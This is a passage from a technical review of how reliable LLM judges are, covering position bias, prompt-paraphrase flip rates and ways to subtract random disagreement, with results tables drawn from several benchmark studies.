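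Averaging over judges also hides position preferences, because preferences for opposite slots offset each other. When the twelve judges assessed which response was more relevant to the request, they chose the first slot both times on 17.9% of pairs and the second on 2.9%, for a position score of +0.20. For naturalness, the figures were 13.2% and 8.6%, and the score was only +0.06, even though the judges chose the same slot twice slightly more often (21.8% of pairs against 20.8%).

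One remedy is to report the primacy and recency shares separately, as Mikhailov and colleagues do. Another is to compute the score for each task. But averaging the absolute scores of many small groups can overstate the bias, because chance alone pushes each score away from zero. A labeler that chose by flipping a fair coin would have an average |PF| of 0.18 on groups of ten pairs.

### Judges of 2023 and 2024

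Shi and colleagues published the final version of their study in December 2025, but the 15 judges in its main results date from 2023 and 2024. On MT-Bench, which has 80 conversational questions in eight categories, the judges compared answers from 30 models with Vicuna-13B's answers, for 2,400 pairs. On DevBench, a software-design benchmark, they compared answers from ten models with human-written answers on 14 criteria with eight questions each, for 1,120 pairs. Every judge saw every pair in both orders. Counting repeated trials and some three-way comparisons, the study includes more than 150,000 judgments. The last three rows below come from an appendix that adds seven open models, some of them from 2025.

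| Judge | PC, MT-Bench | PF, MT-Bench | PC, DevBench | PF, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.76 | −0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.68 | −0.07 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
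| Llama 4 Scout | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 | −0.21 | 0.54 | −0.45 |

Even the most consistent judges changed their preference on 11% to 20% of pairs. All four Claude models lean toward the second slot on both benchmarks, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B lean toward the first. Llama 4 Scout showed no unusual position preference on MT-Bench but picked the second slot almost every time on DevBench, where its choices were also highly stable across repetitions (repetition stability of 0.98).

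How to interpret these scores depends on whether each benchmark allows ties, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The main text lists two permitted answers on MT-Bench and three on DevBench, but an appendix lists the reverse. A random judge would score 0.5 with two permitted answers and 0.33 with three, so Llama 3.1 8B's consistency of 0.47 on DevBench is slightly worse than chance if the benchmark permits two answers and better than chance if it permits three.

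In the three-way comparisons, four judges chose the best of three answers in three different orders, so that each answer appeared once in each position. Position consistency fell for all four, from 0.82 to 0.67 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.70 to 0.34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But three choices must now agree instead of two, and a random judge would be consistent only one time in nine. Some of the decline would therefore happen even if the judges were no more sensitive to order than before. PF is also harder to interpret with three answers, because Shi and colleagues count a choice of the first answer as primacy and a choice of either of the others as recency. A random judge's choice would count as recency two thirds of the time.

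### Why the same judge changes direction

Shi and colleagues emphasize that the direction of the bias can change between tasks. They cite GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lean slightly toward the second slot on MT-Bench and toward the first on DevBench. These are weak examples because the true values behind GPT-4's 0.02 on MT-Bench and GPT-3.5 Turbo's −0.02 on DevBench could both be zero. The standard error of PF would be roughly 0.01 on either benchmark if the pairs were independent, and it is larger in practice because many pairs share a question. Gemma 3n is a much better example, with −0.07 on one benchmark and 0.40 on the other.

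The cause of such reversals is less certain. The two benchmarks differ in subject matter, prompts, baseline answers and treatment of ties. Shi and colleagues fitted a regression to both sets of results to see which factors predicted PF. Removing the judge's identity raised the unexplained variation by 32%, and removing the task raised it by 6%, which shows that PF varies more between judges than between tasks. The quality gap between the answers also mattered, more for consistency than for PF. These results don't help much in explaining reversals, in which a judge's lean depends on the task, because the variables they list do not include combinations of judge and task.

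Gao and colleagues hold more things constant. Their judges compared English-to-Chinese translations from a single benchmark on three criteria, one at a time, in both orders and with ties allowed. QwQ-32B favored the first slot when judging faithfulness to the source (49.3% of choices, against 37.0% for the second) and the second slot when judging fluency (58.3%, against 39.8% for the first). Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored the second slot for fluency and the first for consistency of style. GPT-4o favored the first slot on every criterion, by margins from 16 points for fluency to about 40 for style. Each criterion had its own instructions, so these reversals could still come from the wording rather than the quality being judged.

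An older result shows that small changes in prompt wording can shift position preference. Liusie and colleagues asked Llama-2-chat 7B which of two summaries was more consistent with the source article. It chose the summary in the first slot 17% of the time with one prompt and 56% with a second, which added the heading "Passage" and the words "relative to the passage". Across four models, two prompts and four criteria, this share ranged from 13% to 68%. It was below half in 30 of the 32 cases, so these models mostly favored the second slot.

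Liusie and colleagues also used the score to correct the bias. A model that gives a probability for each slot normally chooses the first when its probability exceeds one half. They moved this threshold until the model chose each slot equally often. Flan-T5 11B had chosen the first slot only 13% to 26% of the time, and the correction raised its agreement with human rankings of pairs of summaries by 4 to 6 percentage points. Flan-T5 3B, which had a much weaker position preference, gained about one point at most. The correction assumes that a model has the same position preference on everything, so it can't help a judge that favors the first slot on some pairs and the second on others in equal measure. After the correction, the first-slot share is 0.5 by construction, so it can't be used to test for remaining bias, but position consistency still can.

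### Judges measured in 2026

Norman and colleagues measured 21 judges on MT-Bench, including several released in 2026. The judges' position bias scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, so models from the same company can differ widely. Before testing the newest models, the team predicted that three designed for extended reasoning would score below 0.05. Gemini 3.1 Pro did, with 0.038, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094. These results don't settle whether reasoning reduces position bias, because the team switched off or cut short the reasoning of all three.

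Some of the published position preference scores are larger than their definition allows. Each score is defined as the distance of the first-slot share from one half. With two permitted answers, that distance is half of |PF|, so it can't exceed half the flip rate. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs after a swap, so its score should be at most about 0.095, but the published score is twice that. Nine of the 17 judges with both figures exceed the limit.

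Ties could explain the discrepancy. MT-Bench permits them, and if the score divides first-slot wins by all answers, an unbiased judge that often answers "tie" would also fall well short of one half. Or the published number may be the difference between the two slots' shares, which is twice the first slot's distance from one half. I can't tell from the definitions which explanation is right, but the second fits the numbers well. Under it, no score exceeds the judge's flip rate by more than 0.006, and an excess that small could arise because the two figures come from separate runs.

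Qwen 3 8B's first-slot share would then be about 10 percentage points from 50%, not the 19 the definition implies, and nearly all of its flips would favor the same slot.

Under either reading, a low score does not guarantee stable verdicts. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.004 but changed 9.5% of its verdicts after a swap, and MiniMax M2.7 scored 0.020 but changed 18.1%. On JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, the average flip rate across the 17 judges was 17.3%, up from 9.9% on MT-Bench, and GPT-4o-mini's reached 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower flip rates on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, at about 2%. The team measured position bias only on MT-Bench, so the direction of the JudgeBench flips is unknown.

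Mikhailov and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown. Twelve judges compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could answer "tie". The team calls primacy and recency pairs "slot locks".

| Judge | Consistency | First-slot lock | Second-slot lock | Position score | Valid in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
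| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.1% | 45.7% | 3.5% | +0.48 | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.9% | 14.5% | 1.5% | +0.19 | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 22.1% | 6.7% | +0.16 | 98.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% | +0.01 | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 0.00 | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.1% | 4.9% | 5.7% | −0.01 | 90.7% |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% | −0.07 | 99.9% |
| Average of all twelve | 64.8% | 15.0% | 4.2% | +0.14 | 84.5% |

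The average judge changed its verdict on 35.2% of pairs. Slot locks, where the judge picks the same slot in both orders and so reverses its verdict, account for 19.2 points of that. The other 16.0 points are moves into or out of a tie. A study that counted only full reversals would find little more than half as much inconsistency in the same answers. The three judges with the strongest lean toward the first slot gave valid verdicts in both orders on only 60% to 71% of pairs, so their scores cover only those pairs.

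The judges favored the first slot in every language, but to different degrees:

| Language | Position score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| English | +0.21 | 60.3% |
| Norwegian | +0.20 | 59.1% |
| Spanish | +0.20 | 59.4% |
| Urdu | +0.11 | 73.4% |
| French | +0.09 | 64.6% |
| Yoruba | +0.08 | 65.6% |
| Hindi | +0.07 | 71.1% |

The gap between the top three and bottom three languages is too large to be chance, but language may not be the reason. The judges saw one prompt template in French and Hindi and another in the other five languages, and French and Hindi have two of the three lowest scores. The English responses came from older models and included summaries of news articles, which the other languages did not have. In Yoruba, more than a quarter of the expected verdicts were missing or unreadable. Mikhailov and colleagues caution against attributing the differences to language alone.

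### Labels and rubric order

In most of these experiments, the first option is also called "A" or "Response A". Swapping the options therefore can't separate a preference for the second position from a preference for the letter B, because the labels stay in place. Calling the first option "B" in half of the trials separates the two effects. The wording of the labels can also affect the judge's choice. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey's essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that eight models chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Small changes to the labels or the prompt, such as writing "(A)" and "(B)" instead, moved this by 5 to 10 points or more. Abstract labels such as "ID_123" reduced the bias by 4 to 7 points but often did not remove it. With one style of label, telling the judge to avoid position bias increased its preference for the second option by more than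 5 points.

Position can matter even when the judge sees only one text. In rubric scoring, the judge reads a list of score levels with descriptions and chooses the one that fits. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treat this as a multiple-choice question and extend the first-slot share to five positions. They listed the five scores in ten orders, so that each score appeared in each position twice. A judge that gave a text the same score every time would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was within about a percentage point of 20% for both.

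These position preferences can change which answer ranks first. When Xu and colleagues ranked several models' answers to the same prompt, changing the order of the rubric changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. The order in which the judging prompt listed criteria, such as coherence and relevance, also shifted the scores. Averaging over different orders reduced the bias, and random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Averaging improved agreement with human ratings mainly for judges that had a strong position preference.

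## Paraphrase flip rates

The paraphrase flip rate is the share of items on which a labeler's answer changes when a researcher rewords the instruction but keeps its meaning. An item can be a pair of options or a single text to score or classify. Rewording the instruction is a less controlled change than swapping the options. If a labeler picks one response when asked "Which response is better?" and the other when told "Pick the stronger response", it may be unstable, or it may be responding to a small difference in meaning. The rate therefore depends on how well the rewordings preserve the meaning, as well as on how the researcher counts changes.

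### One set of answers, several flip rates

Suppose a researcher writes three versions of an instruction, and a labeler chooses between X and Y on the same ten pairs under each version. Its choice changes between versions on three of the pairs.

| Pair | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | X | X | X |
| 8 | X | X | Y |
| 9 | X | Y | Y |
| 10 | Y | X | X |

Comparing every version of each pair with every other takes 30 comparisons, three per pair. Pairs 8, 9 and 10 produce two disagreements each, so the flip rate is 6 in 30, or 20%. The researcher could instead compare two of the versions with a third, the reference, which takes 20 comparisons. The rate is then 25% with version 1 as the reference, 15% with version 2 and 20% with version 3. The all-pairs rate is the average of these three, so it doesn't depend on the choice of reference. A stricter method counts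 a pair as flipped if any of its versions disagree, which gives three pairs in ten, or 30%.

The strict count also grows with the number of versions, even if wording has no effect, just as the waver fraction grows with the number of runs. The all-pairs rate does not grow with the number of versions.

Researchers also choose whether to compare single answers or majority answers. Suppose a labeler picks X with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under another. If the researcher asks once under each wording, the answers differ 42% of the time. If the researcher asks many times and compares the most frequent answers, they almost never differ, because X wins under both wordings. A labeler that picks X with probability 0.7 under every wording would produce the same two results, so neither method can distinguish the labeler affected by wording from the one that is only noisy. To tell them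 apart, the researcher needs to repeat identical prompts.

The researcher can also reword the material being judged instead of the instruction. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a language model rewrote the reasoning at the faulty step in 285 step-by-step records of failed tasks, and judges tried to find that step. GPT-4.1 found it in 174 of the original records and 178 of the rewritten ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 167 and 168. But stable accuracy doesn't imply a low flip rate, since a judge could lose ten correct answers and gain ten others with no change in accuracy. Rewording the material is a fair test only if the right answer depends on meaning alone. If the labeler is choosing the better written of two responses, rewording them may change the right answer.

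### The JudgeSense results

Bellibatlu and colleagues reword only the instruction. The current version of their benchmark, JudgeSense, has 880 items in four tasks. The judge decides whether a statement is factually correct, scores the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, picks the more relevant of two passages for a search query, or picks the better of two responses to a question. Each task has five instruction templates, and each item appears under two of them, assigned at random and balanced across the correct answers. Twenty-five judges from eight companies answered at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it.

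The benchmark's agreement score is the share of items on which a judge gives the same answer under both wordings, or one minus the paraphrase flip rate. The judges also answered identical prompts a second time, which shows how often they agree with themselves. The loss is the repeat agreement minus the agreement across wordings, so it excludes the flips expected from repetition alone. A loss of 0.181 means rewording changed about 18 more answers per 100 items than repeating did.

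| Task | Items | Permitted answers | Judges counted | Average loss | Clears 0.02 with judges grouped by vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 250 | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 | yes |
| Factuality | 250 | yes or no | 24 | 0.057 | yes |
| Preference | 130 | A or B | 20 | 0.045 | narrowly misses |
| Relevance | 250 | A or B | 24 | 0.034 | no |

The number of judges varies because the team excluded 13 of the 100 judge-task combinations as uninterpretable. The team warns against interpreting any combination in which the judge rarely repeats its own answer.

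The team set a threshold of 0.02 before judging whether a loss mattered in practice. All four average losses exceed that threshold in a statistical test if the 25 judges are treated as independent. They are not fully independent, because seven are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and models from one company may share weaknesses. When the judges are grouped by vendor, only coherence and factuality pass the test. Preference narrowly fails after the team corrects for testing four tasks, and relevance is not close. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would pass.

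Coherence has the largest loss partly because it has the most possible answers. A move from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale counts as a flip, and most flips were one-point changes like this. When the team reduced the scale to two categories, 4 or above and below 4, the coherence loss shrank by 58.6% to about 0.075, which is about a third larger than the loss on factuality. Small losses on two-answer tasks are harder to interpret, because at temperature zero a judge can become much less confident without changing its answer. The low loss on relevance could mean that judges are stable when they compare passages, or that two possible answers are too few to show their instability.

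The averages are more reliable than the results for single judges. The loss on coherence differed by 0.270 between the most and least sensitive of the 19 judges, so the choice of judge matters a lot on that task. But 36 of the 87 readable combinations had too little data to detect an effect of the size observed. The design also can't identify which template caused an effect, because no item appears under more than one pair of templates.

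### When two wordings ask different things

These losses measure sensitivity to wording only if both templates in a pair ask the same question. The withdrawn first version of JudgeSense failed that condition. Four of its five factuality templates asked whether a response was accurate, but the fifth asked, "Does this response contain factual errors?" and told the judge to answer NO if the response was accurate. A judge that considered a response accurate would correctly answer YES to any of the first four and NO to the fifth, and the software counted this as a flip.

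The team had tried to prevent this by asking GPT-4o-mini whether the two prompts in each pair were equivalent. It approved 494 of the 500 pairs, and the six it rejected were all factuality pairs. Five templates form ten possible pairs, four of which include the inverted template, so the defect should have affected about 50 of the 125 factuality pairs. Eight of the nine judges had published agreement scores of about 0.600 on all 125 pairs and 0.630 on the 119 approved pairs, and both scores correspond to agreement on 75 pairs. This is consistent with the judges agreeing with themselves on every ordinary pair and "flipping" on every inverted one. If so, GPT-4o-mini approved 44 of the 50 pairs whose prompts asked opposite questions.

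Eight unrelated models all changed their answers on about 37% of the pairs. Bellibatlu and colleagues concluded that such a uniform rate must come from a defect in the benchmark. When they converted the answers to a common meaning, all eight models scored 1.000.

The current version leaves out inverted templates. The team argues that handling a reversed question is a comprehension skill, separate from stability, but acknowledges that dropping these hard cases can only make judges look more consistent. Judges do meet reversed questions in practice. For example, *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark for legal tasks, includes negative criteria, which describe faults. Its judging prompt takes several paragraphs to explain that a response "meets" a negative criterion when it has the fault, and should then lose points.

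On the preference and relevance tasks, the withdrawn version's perfect scores were just as uninformative. Eight of the nine judges answered "A" to every item under every wording, which gave them a paraphrase flip rate of zero. When the team published that version, they could not tell whether this was position bias or whether the first option was the better one more often than chance. The current version shows each pair in both orders, so a judge that always answers "A" is right half the time. While rebuilding the benchmark, the team also found that the software had assigned templates in the same alternating pattern as the correct and incorrect answers, so anyone could have worked out an item's correct answer from its two templates.

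Automated checks can't easily detect a change in how strict an instruction is. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied judges that read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions and answer "safe" or "unsafe". Replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" keeps the force of a rule, but "should avoid" weakens it and could justifiably change the verdict on a borderline case. So three annotators compared each rewrite with the original policy on six points, including the rule's force, its exceptions and the level of risk it implies. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found all six points unchanged. About 97% of the rewrites passed on the first attempt, and the team replaced the rest.

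JudgeSense has no human check of this kind, and the team says it assumes its templates are equivalent. Different preference templates ask for the response that is "better", "of higher quality" or "stronger". A short, blunt answer might be better for the user and still seem lower in quality, though most readers would treat the three wordings as the same question.

Yagubyan's study used two instructions that differ more from each other, and they produced different majority outcomes in five of 20 cases. One asks the judge to consider overall quality, helpfulness, correctness and completeness. The other omits that list, asks which response better satisfies the user's request, and tells the judge to think step by step. Some of the changed outcomes may come from the different standard or the added reasoning.

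Wordings can also differ in how strictly they specify the answer format. Two of JudgeSense's relevance templates, both flagged by its automated audit, ask for "A or B" without insisting on a single letter. On that task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable answers to 32.7% of the prompts in one arm of the comparison and 12.2% in the other. The software counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement, so much of the judge's apparent loss of 0.158 reflects formatting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also declined about a quarter of the relevance prompts, which came from a medical collection, while Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. JudgeSense excludes refusals from the score, though a judge may refuse under one wording and answer under another.

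### Different rewordings, different flip rates

Rewording a text can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models to classify conditions from regulations and company rules by whether a fixed procedure could check them or they needed judgment. For example, software can check that "logs are retained for 24 months", but deciding whether "the disclosure is adequate" takes judgment. Rhodes then reworded the conditions without changing the instructions. This is a fair test because the right classification depends only on the condition's meaning.

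Rhodes reworded the conditions in two ways. In one test, Claude Haiku wrote paraphrases and then checked that each kept the original meaning. In the other, a program placed the condition inside fixed, neutral phrases, with no language model involved. Both tests used contested conditions, on which the four models had disagreed, and a control group on which they had all agreed. The table shows the share of conditions on which a model contradicted its own label.

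| Model | LLM paraphrases, contested | LLM paraphrases, control | Fixed templates, contested | Fixed templates, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 8% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Opus | 28% | 6% | 33% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 25% | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 10% | 20% | 27% |

GPT-4o looks stable under paraphrases but very unstable under templates. Claude Sonnet shows the reverse pattern, and Claude Opus is unstable under both. The models' ranking therefore depends on which test a researcher runs.

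Random variation explains little of this. When Rhodes requested the same labels months later with the original wording, GPT-4o repeated 97.2% of them and Claude Opus 99.0%. Rhodes attributes GPT-4o's stability under paraphrase to its tendency to answer "judgment" to almost everything. GPT-4o labeled only 18% of the regulatory conditions checkable, the lowest share of any model. The templates changed this tendency, but paraphrases rarely did.

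The two tests are not perfectly comparable because they used different numbers of contested conditions (134 and 172). The rate also counts a condition if the model contradicts itself anywhere across the variants, so it depends on how many variants each method produced. Still, these differences are unlikely to account for the gap between 15% and 44%, and they can't easily explain why the gap is reversed for Claude Sonnet.

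Weng and colleagues found similar variation with policies instead of conditions. They tested three kinds of equivalent rewrite: changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms of the same force, and moving the exceptions to a separate section at the front. The next table shows the share of verdicts that changed after a rewrite, minus the share that changed when the judge was given the identical policy again. Negative values mean the rewrites changed fewer verdicts than repetition did.

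| Judge | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Moved exceptions | Changes on identical reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 6.3% |

Replacing words, which is what most people mean by paraphrasing, had the smallest effect on every judge in the table. Only some judges fit Weng and colleagues' description of moved exceptions as the universal weakness. Gemini 3 Flash changed more verdicts when the sentence structure changed than when exceptions moved, and GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable judge in the study, showed no effect from any of the three rewrites. Any two judges flipped on mostly different records.

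Moving the exceptions to the front is the most debatable of the three rewrites. It keeps every rule but, as the team acknowledges, may draw more attention to the exceptions. A researcher who considers emphasis part of the meaning would not count the resulting flips as errors.

The rates for Gemini 3 Flash also depend heavily on how the researcher treats unreadable answers. Its average excess across the three kinds of rewrite is 7.6% if the researcher leaves those answers out and 26.6% if each one counts as a flip.

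### Reversing the criterion

A labeler that ignores its instructions has a paraphrase flip rate of zero. In the crudest case, it gives the same answer to every item. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked their judges for this and found that even the least varied judge on any task had a mix of answers comparable to a 70–30 split between two options. But a labeler can vary its answers from item to item and still ignore the instruction, by applying its own idea of a good response whatever the criterion. To detect this, the researcher must change the meaning of the criterion and check whether the answer changes.

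Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran such a test on 1,000 medical conversations from the benchmark HealthBench. Each conversation comes with criteria written by clinicians, and the judge decides whether a chatbot's response satisfies one of them. Another model, Mistral-7B, rewrote the criteria to reverse their meaning, and the team inspected the results. The conversation and response stayed the same, so the judge's verdict should have changed. It usually did not:

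| Verdicts on the original and reversed criteria | Responses by Gemma | Responses by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied one and violated the other | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Violated both | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Satisfied both | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Bagaria and colleagues count every unchanged verdict as a failure, which gives failure rates of 83.2% and 67.8%. That is probably too harsh, because a response can violate both a criterion and its opposite. Suppose the original criterion requires the response to tell a patient to take a drug with food, and the reversed one requires it to say that the drug works best on an empty stomach. A response that never mentions food violates both, and a careful judge would mark it "violated" twice. If the reversed criterion only required the response not to recommend taking the drug with food, the same response would satisfy it. Most of the unchanged verdicts are "violated"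 both times, so the true failure rate depends on how Mistral-7B reversed each criterion. Only the 0.8% and 3.1% in the bottom row are contradictory under either kind of reversal.

In a companion experiment, the team kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one response to satisfy it and another to violate it. On 493 such pairs, the judge got both responses right 37.7% of the time, got both wrong 17.8% of the time, and gave both the same verdict 44% of the time. A judge that flipped a coin for each response would score 25%, 25% and 50%. Some of the responses may not have done what Mistral-7B intended, although the team inspected these too. Even so, a judge this close to chance could easily leave its verdict unchanged because it is not following the criterion.

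The judge in both experiments was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about stronger judges. Stronger judges can also depart from their instructions, as some of the errors listed in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) show. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 marked a correct answer as a violation because the answer did not explicitly call a safeguard necessary, though the criterion did not require that. In another, a judge ignored its criterion and rewarded a response for being in English because the user had written in English. A judge that substitutes its own standard may give the same verdict under every rewording, and its low flip rate would make it look reliable.

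Besides testing the judges on equivalent rewrites of the policy, Weng and colleagues gave each judge a strict and a lenient version for 200 records. Switching from the strict to the lenient version changed between 32.0% and 70.5% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. All but one of the 516 changes went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should have. The judges' low flip rates on equivalent rewrites therefore can't come from ignoring the policy.

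For each of the five judges, the lenient policy changed more than three times as many verdicts as the most disruptive equivalent rewrite did. These figures don't support the team's conclusion that the judges respond about as strongly to cosmetic changes in the policy as to real ones.

The direction of the changes is also a weak test of whether the right verdicts changed. In the study's main sample from this benchmark, half of the records have different human labels under strict and lenient readings. If the 200 records have the same mix, a perfect judge would change about half of its verdicts. In that case, DeepSeek V3.2, which changed 70.5%, must have changed some that should have stayed the same, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which changed 32.0%, must have missed some that should have changed.

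## Separating random flips from frame effects

Paraphrase flip rates were easier to interpret when researchers also repeated identical prompts and subtracted the flips that repetition alone produced. The same subtraction works for swapped options or any other frame. The remaining flip rate depends on whether researchers repeat the prompt under both frames or only one, and some published studies repeat only one.

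### What the subtraction leaves

Suppose a labeler picks X with probability p under one frame and q under another, and answers once under each. The two answers disagree if they are X then Y or Y then X, which happens with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If the frame has no effect, p equals q and the expected flip rate becomes 2p(1 − p). This is how often the labeler disagrees with itself when it sees the same prompt twice, and it is zero only if the labeler always gives the same answer.

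The repeat disagreement is 2p(1 − p) under the first frame and 2q(1 − q) under the second, so the average of the two is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting that average from the raw disagreement gives

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

The excess disagreement therefore equals the square of the probability shift. It is zero when the frame has no effect, however noisy the labeler is, and positive otherwise. In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues subtract repeat disagreement and give the general formula for any number of answers, which is half the sum of the squared differences in each answer's probability.

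Squaring makes small shifts look very small. A shift of 10 percentage points produces an excess of 1%, and a shift of 50 points produces 25%. Two labelers with the same average shift can therefore have very different excesses. If a frame moves the choice probability by 20 points on every pair, the excess is 4%. If it completely reverses the choice on a fifth of the pairs and has no effect on the rest, the excess is 20%.

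The raw disagreement is still useful because the average size of the shift always lies between the excess and the raw disagreement. The excess is a lower limit because it is the average squared shift, and squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. The raw disagreement is an upper limit because it equals the size of the shift plus a noise term (twice the smaller probability times one minus the larger). For the leaning labeler, the excess is 1%, the raw disagreement is 26%, and the true shift is 10 points. The two limits are equal when the labeler has no noise.

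### Repeating only one frame

Measuring repeat disagreement under both frames takes at least four answers per pair. Many researchers save one by repeating only the original prompt, and subtract 2p(1 − p) alone. That leaves

(q − p)(1 − 2p)

This can be zero or negative even when the frame has a real effect. In the two examples below, the second frame makes the labeler choose X every time.

| | p = 0.5, q = 1 | p = 0.8, q = 1 |
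|---|---|---|
| Raw disagreement | 50% | 20% |
| Repeat disagreement, first frame | 50% | 32% |
| Repeat disagreement, second frame | 0% | 0% |
| Excess, subtracting the first frame only | 0% | −12% |
| Excess, subtracting the second frame only | 50% | 20% |
| Excess, subtracting the average of both | 25% | 4% |

In the first example, a labeler with no preference becomes certain, yet the one-frame excess is zero. In the second, the frame strengthens a preference the labeler already had. Its answers become steadier, so they disagree less across the two frames than across repeats of the first prompt. The one-frame excess is negative whenever a frame pushes the labeler further in the direction it already leaned.

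If the labeler always gives the same answer under the repeated frame, p is 0 or 1 and the one-frame excess equals the size of the shift, not its square. An excess of 9% can therefore mean an average shift of 9 points in one study and a typical shift of 30 points in another.

### Fifteen judges, twelve tests

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) applied a correction of this kind to eight typed decision models (TDMs) and seven LLM judges. TDMs return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, and most are language models retrained for this purpose. At the median, a 2026 LLM judge costs 37 times as much per judgment as a TDM.

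Most of the test material comes from Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, who changed prompts in ways that should not affect a judge's verdict. They reported the robustness rate (RR), the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the change, and the consistency rate (CR), the share that stayed the same when they repeated the prompt. Lukassen and colleagues combine the two:

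E = CR − RR

This is the raw disagreement minus the disagreement between repeated answers to the original prompt, so it is a one-frame excess. Each judge answered 972 original prompts twice and 13,251 changed prompts once.

Nine of the twelve tests follow Ye and colleagues. One swaps the two responses. Others replace the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with the names of strong and weak AI models, or add a claim that 60% to 90% of people prefer the worse response, a mention of what one assistant likes to eat, or an identity such as "refugee" for one assistant. The rest alter a response by adding an invented citation, padding it, rewriting it in an emotional tone or breaking its reasoning. Broken reasoning ought to change the verdict, so for that test the team counts the verdicts that stay the same. The team added three tests, which put the invented citation on the better response, pad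 the better response, and add a neutral identity, "Software engineer", as a control.

The table gives the lowest and highest excess in each group, in verdicts per 100.

| Test | Eight TDMs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five LLM judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses swapped | 8 to 24 | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Claimed majority | 3 to 27 | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Model names | 2 to 21 | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |
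| Irrelevant note | 1 to 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 |
| Identity note | 2 to 9 | 4 | 3 | 0 to 2 |
| Neutral note | 2 to 5 | 4 | 4 | −1 to 2 |
| Emotional tone | 24 to 39 | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Citation on better response | 8 to 38 | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Citation on worse response | 8 to 18 | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Padding on better response | 2 to 14 | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Padding on worse response | 0 to 10 | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
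| Broken reasoning overlooked | 1 to 12 | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 |

The largest numbers come from changes to tone, citations and padding, which are part of the response a user reads, so they are not framing effects in the sense used here. An angry or frightened explanation of a math problem may really be worse, and the team acknowledges that its rewrites may have changed the responses' clarity as well as their tone. The first six rows are closer to frames, although a claimed majority would be relevant evidence if it were true. In those rows, no 2026 LLM judge has an excess above 7, while some TDMs exceed 20.

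Correcting for random flips changes which group looks better. The median TDM beats the median 2026 LLM judge on the robustness rate in eight of the eleven tests where the verdict should stay the same. It beats the judge on the excess in only three, because TDMs almost never change a verdict on an identical prompt and LLM judges sometimes do. The raw robustness rate counts an LLM judge's noise against it, while subtracting that noise tends to understate the frame effect on a noisy judge.

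### Testing whether an excess is chance

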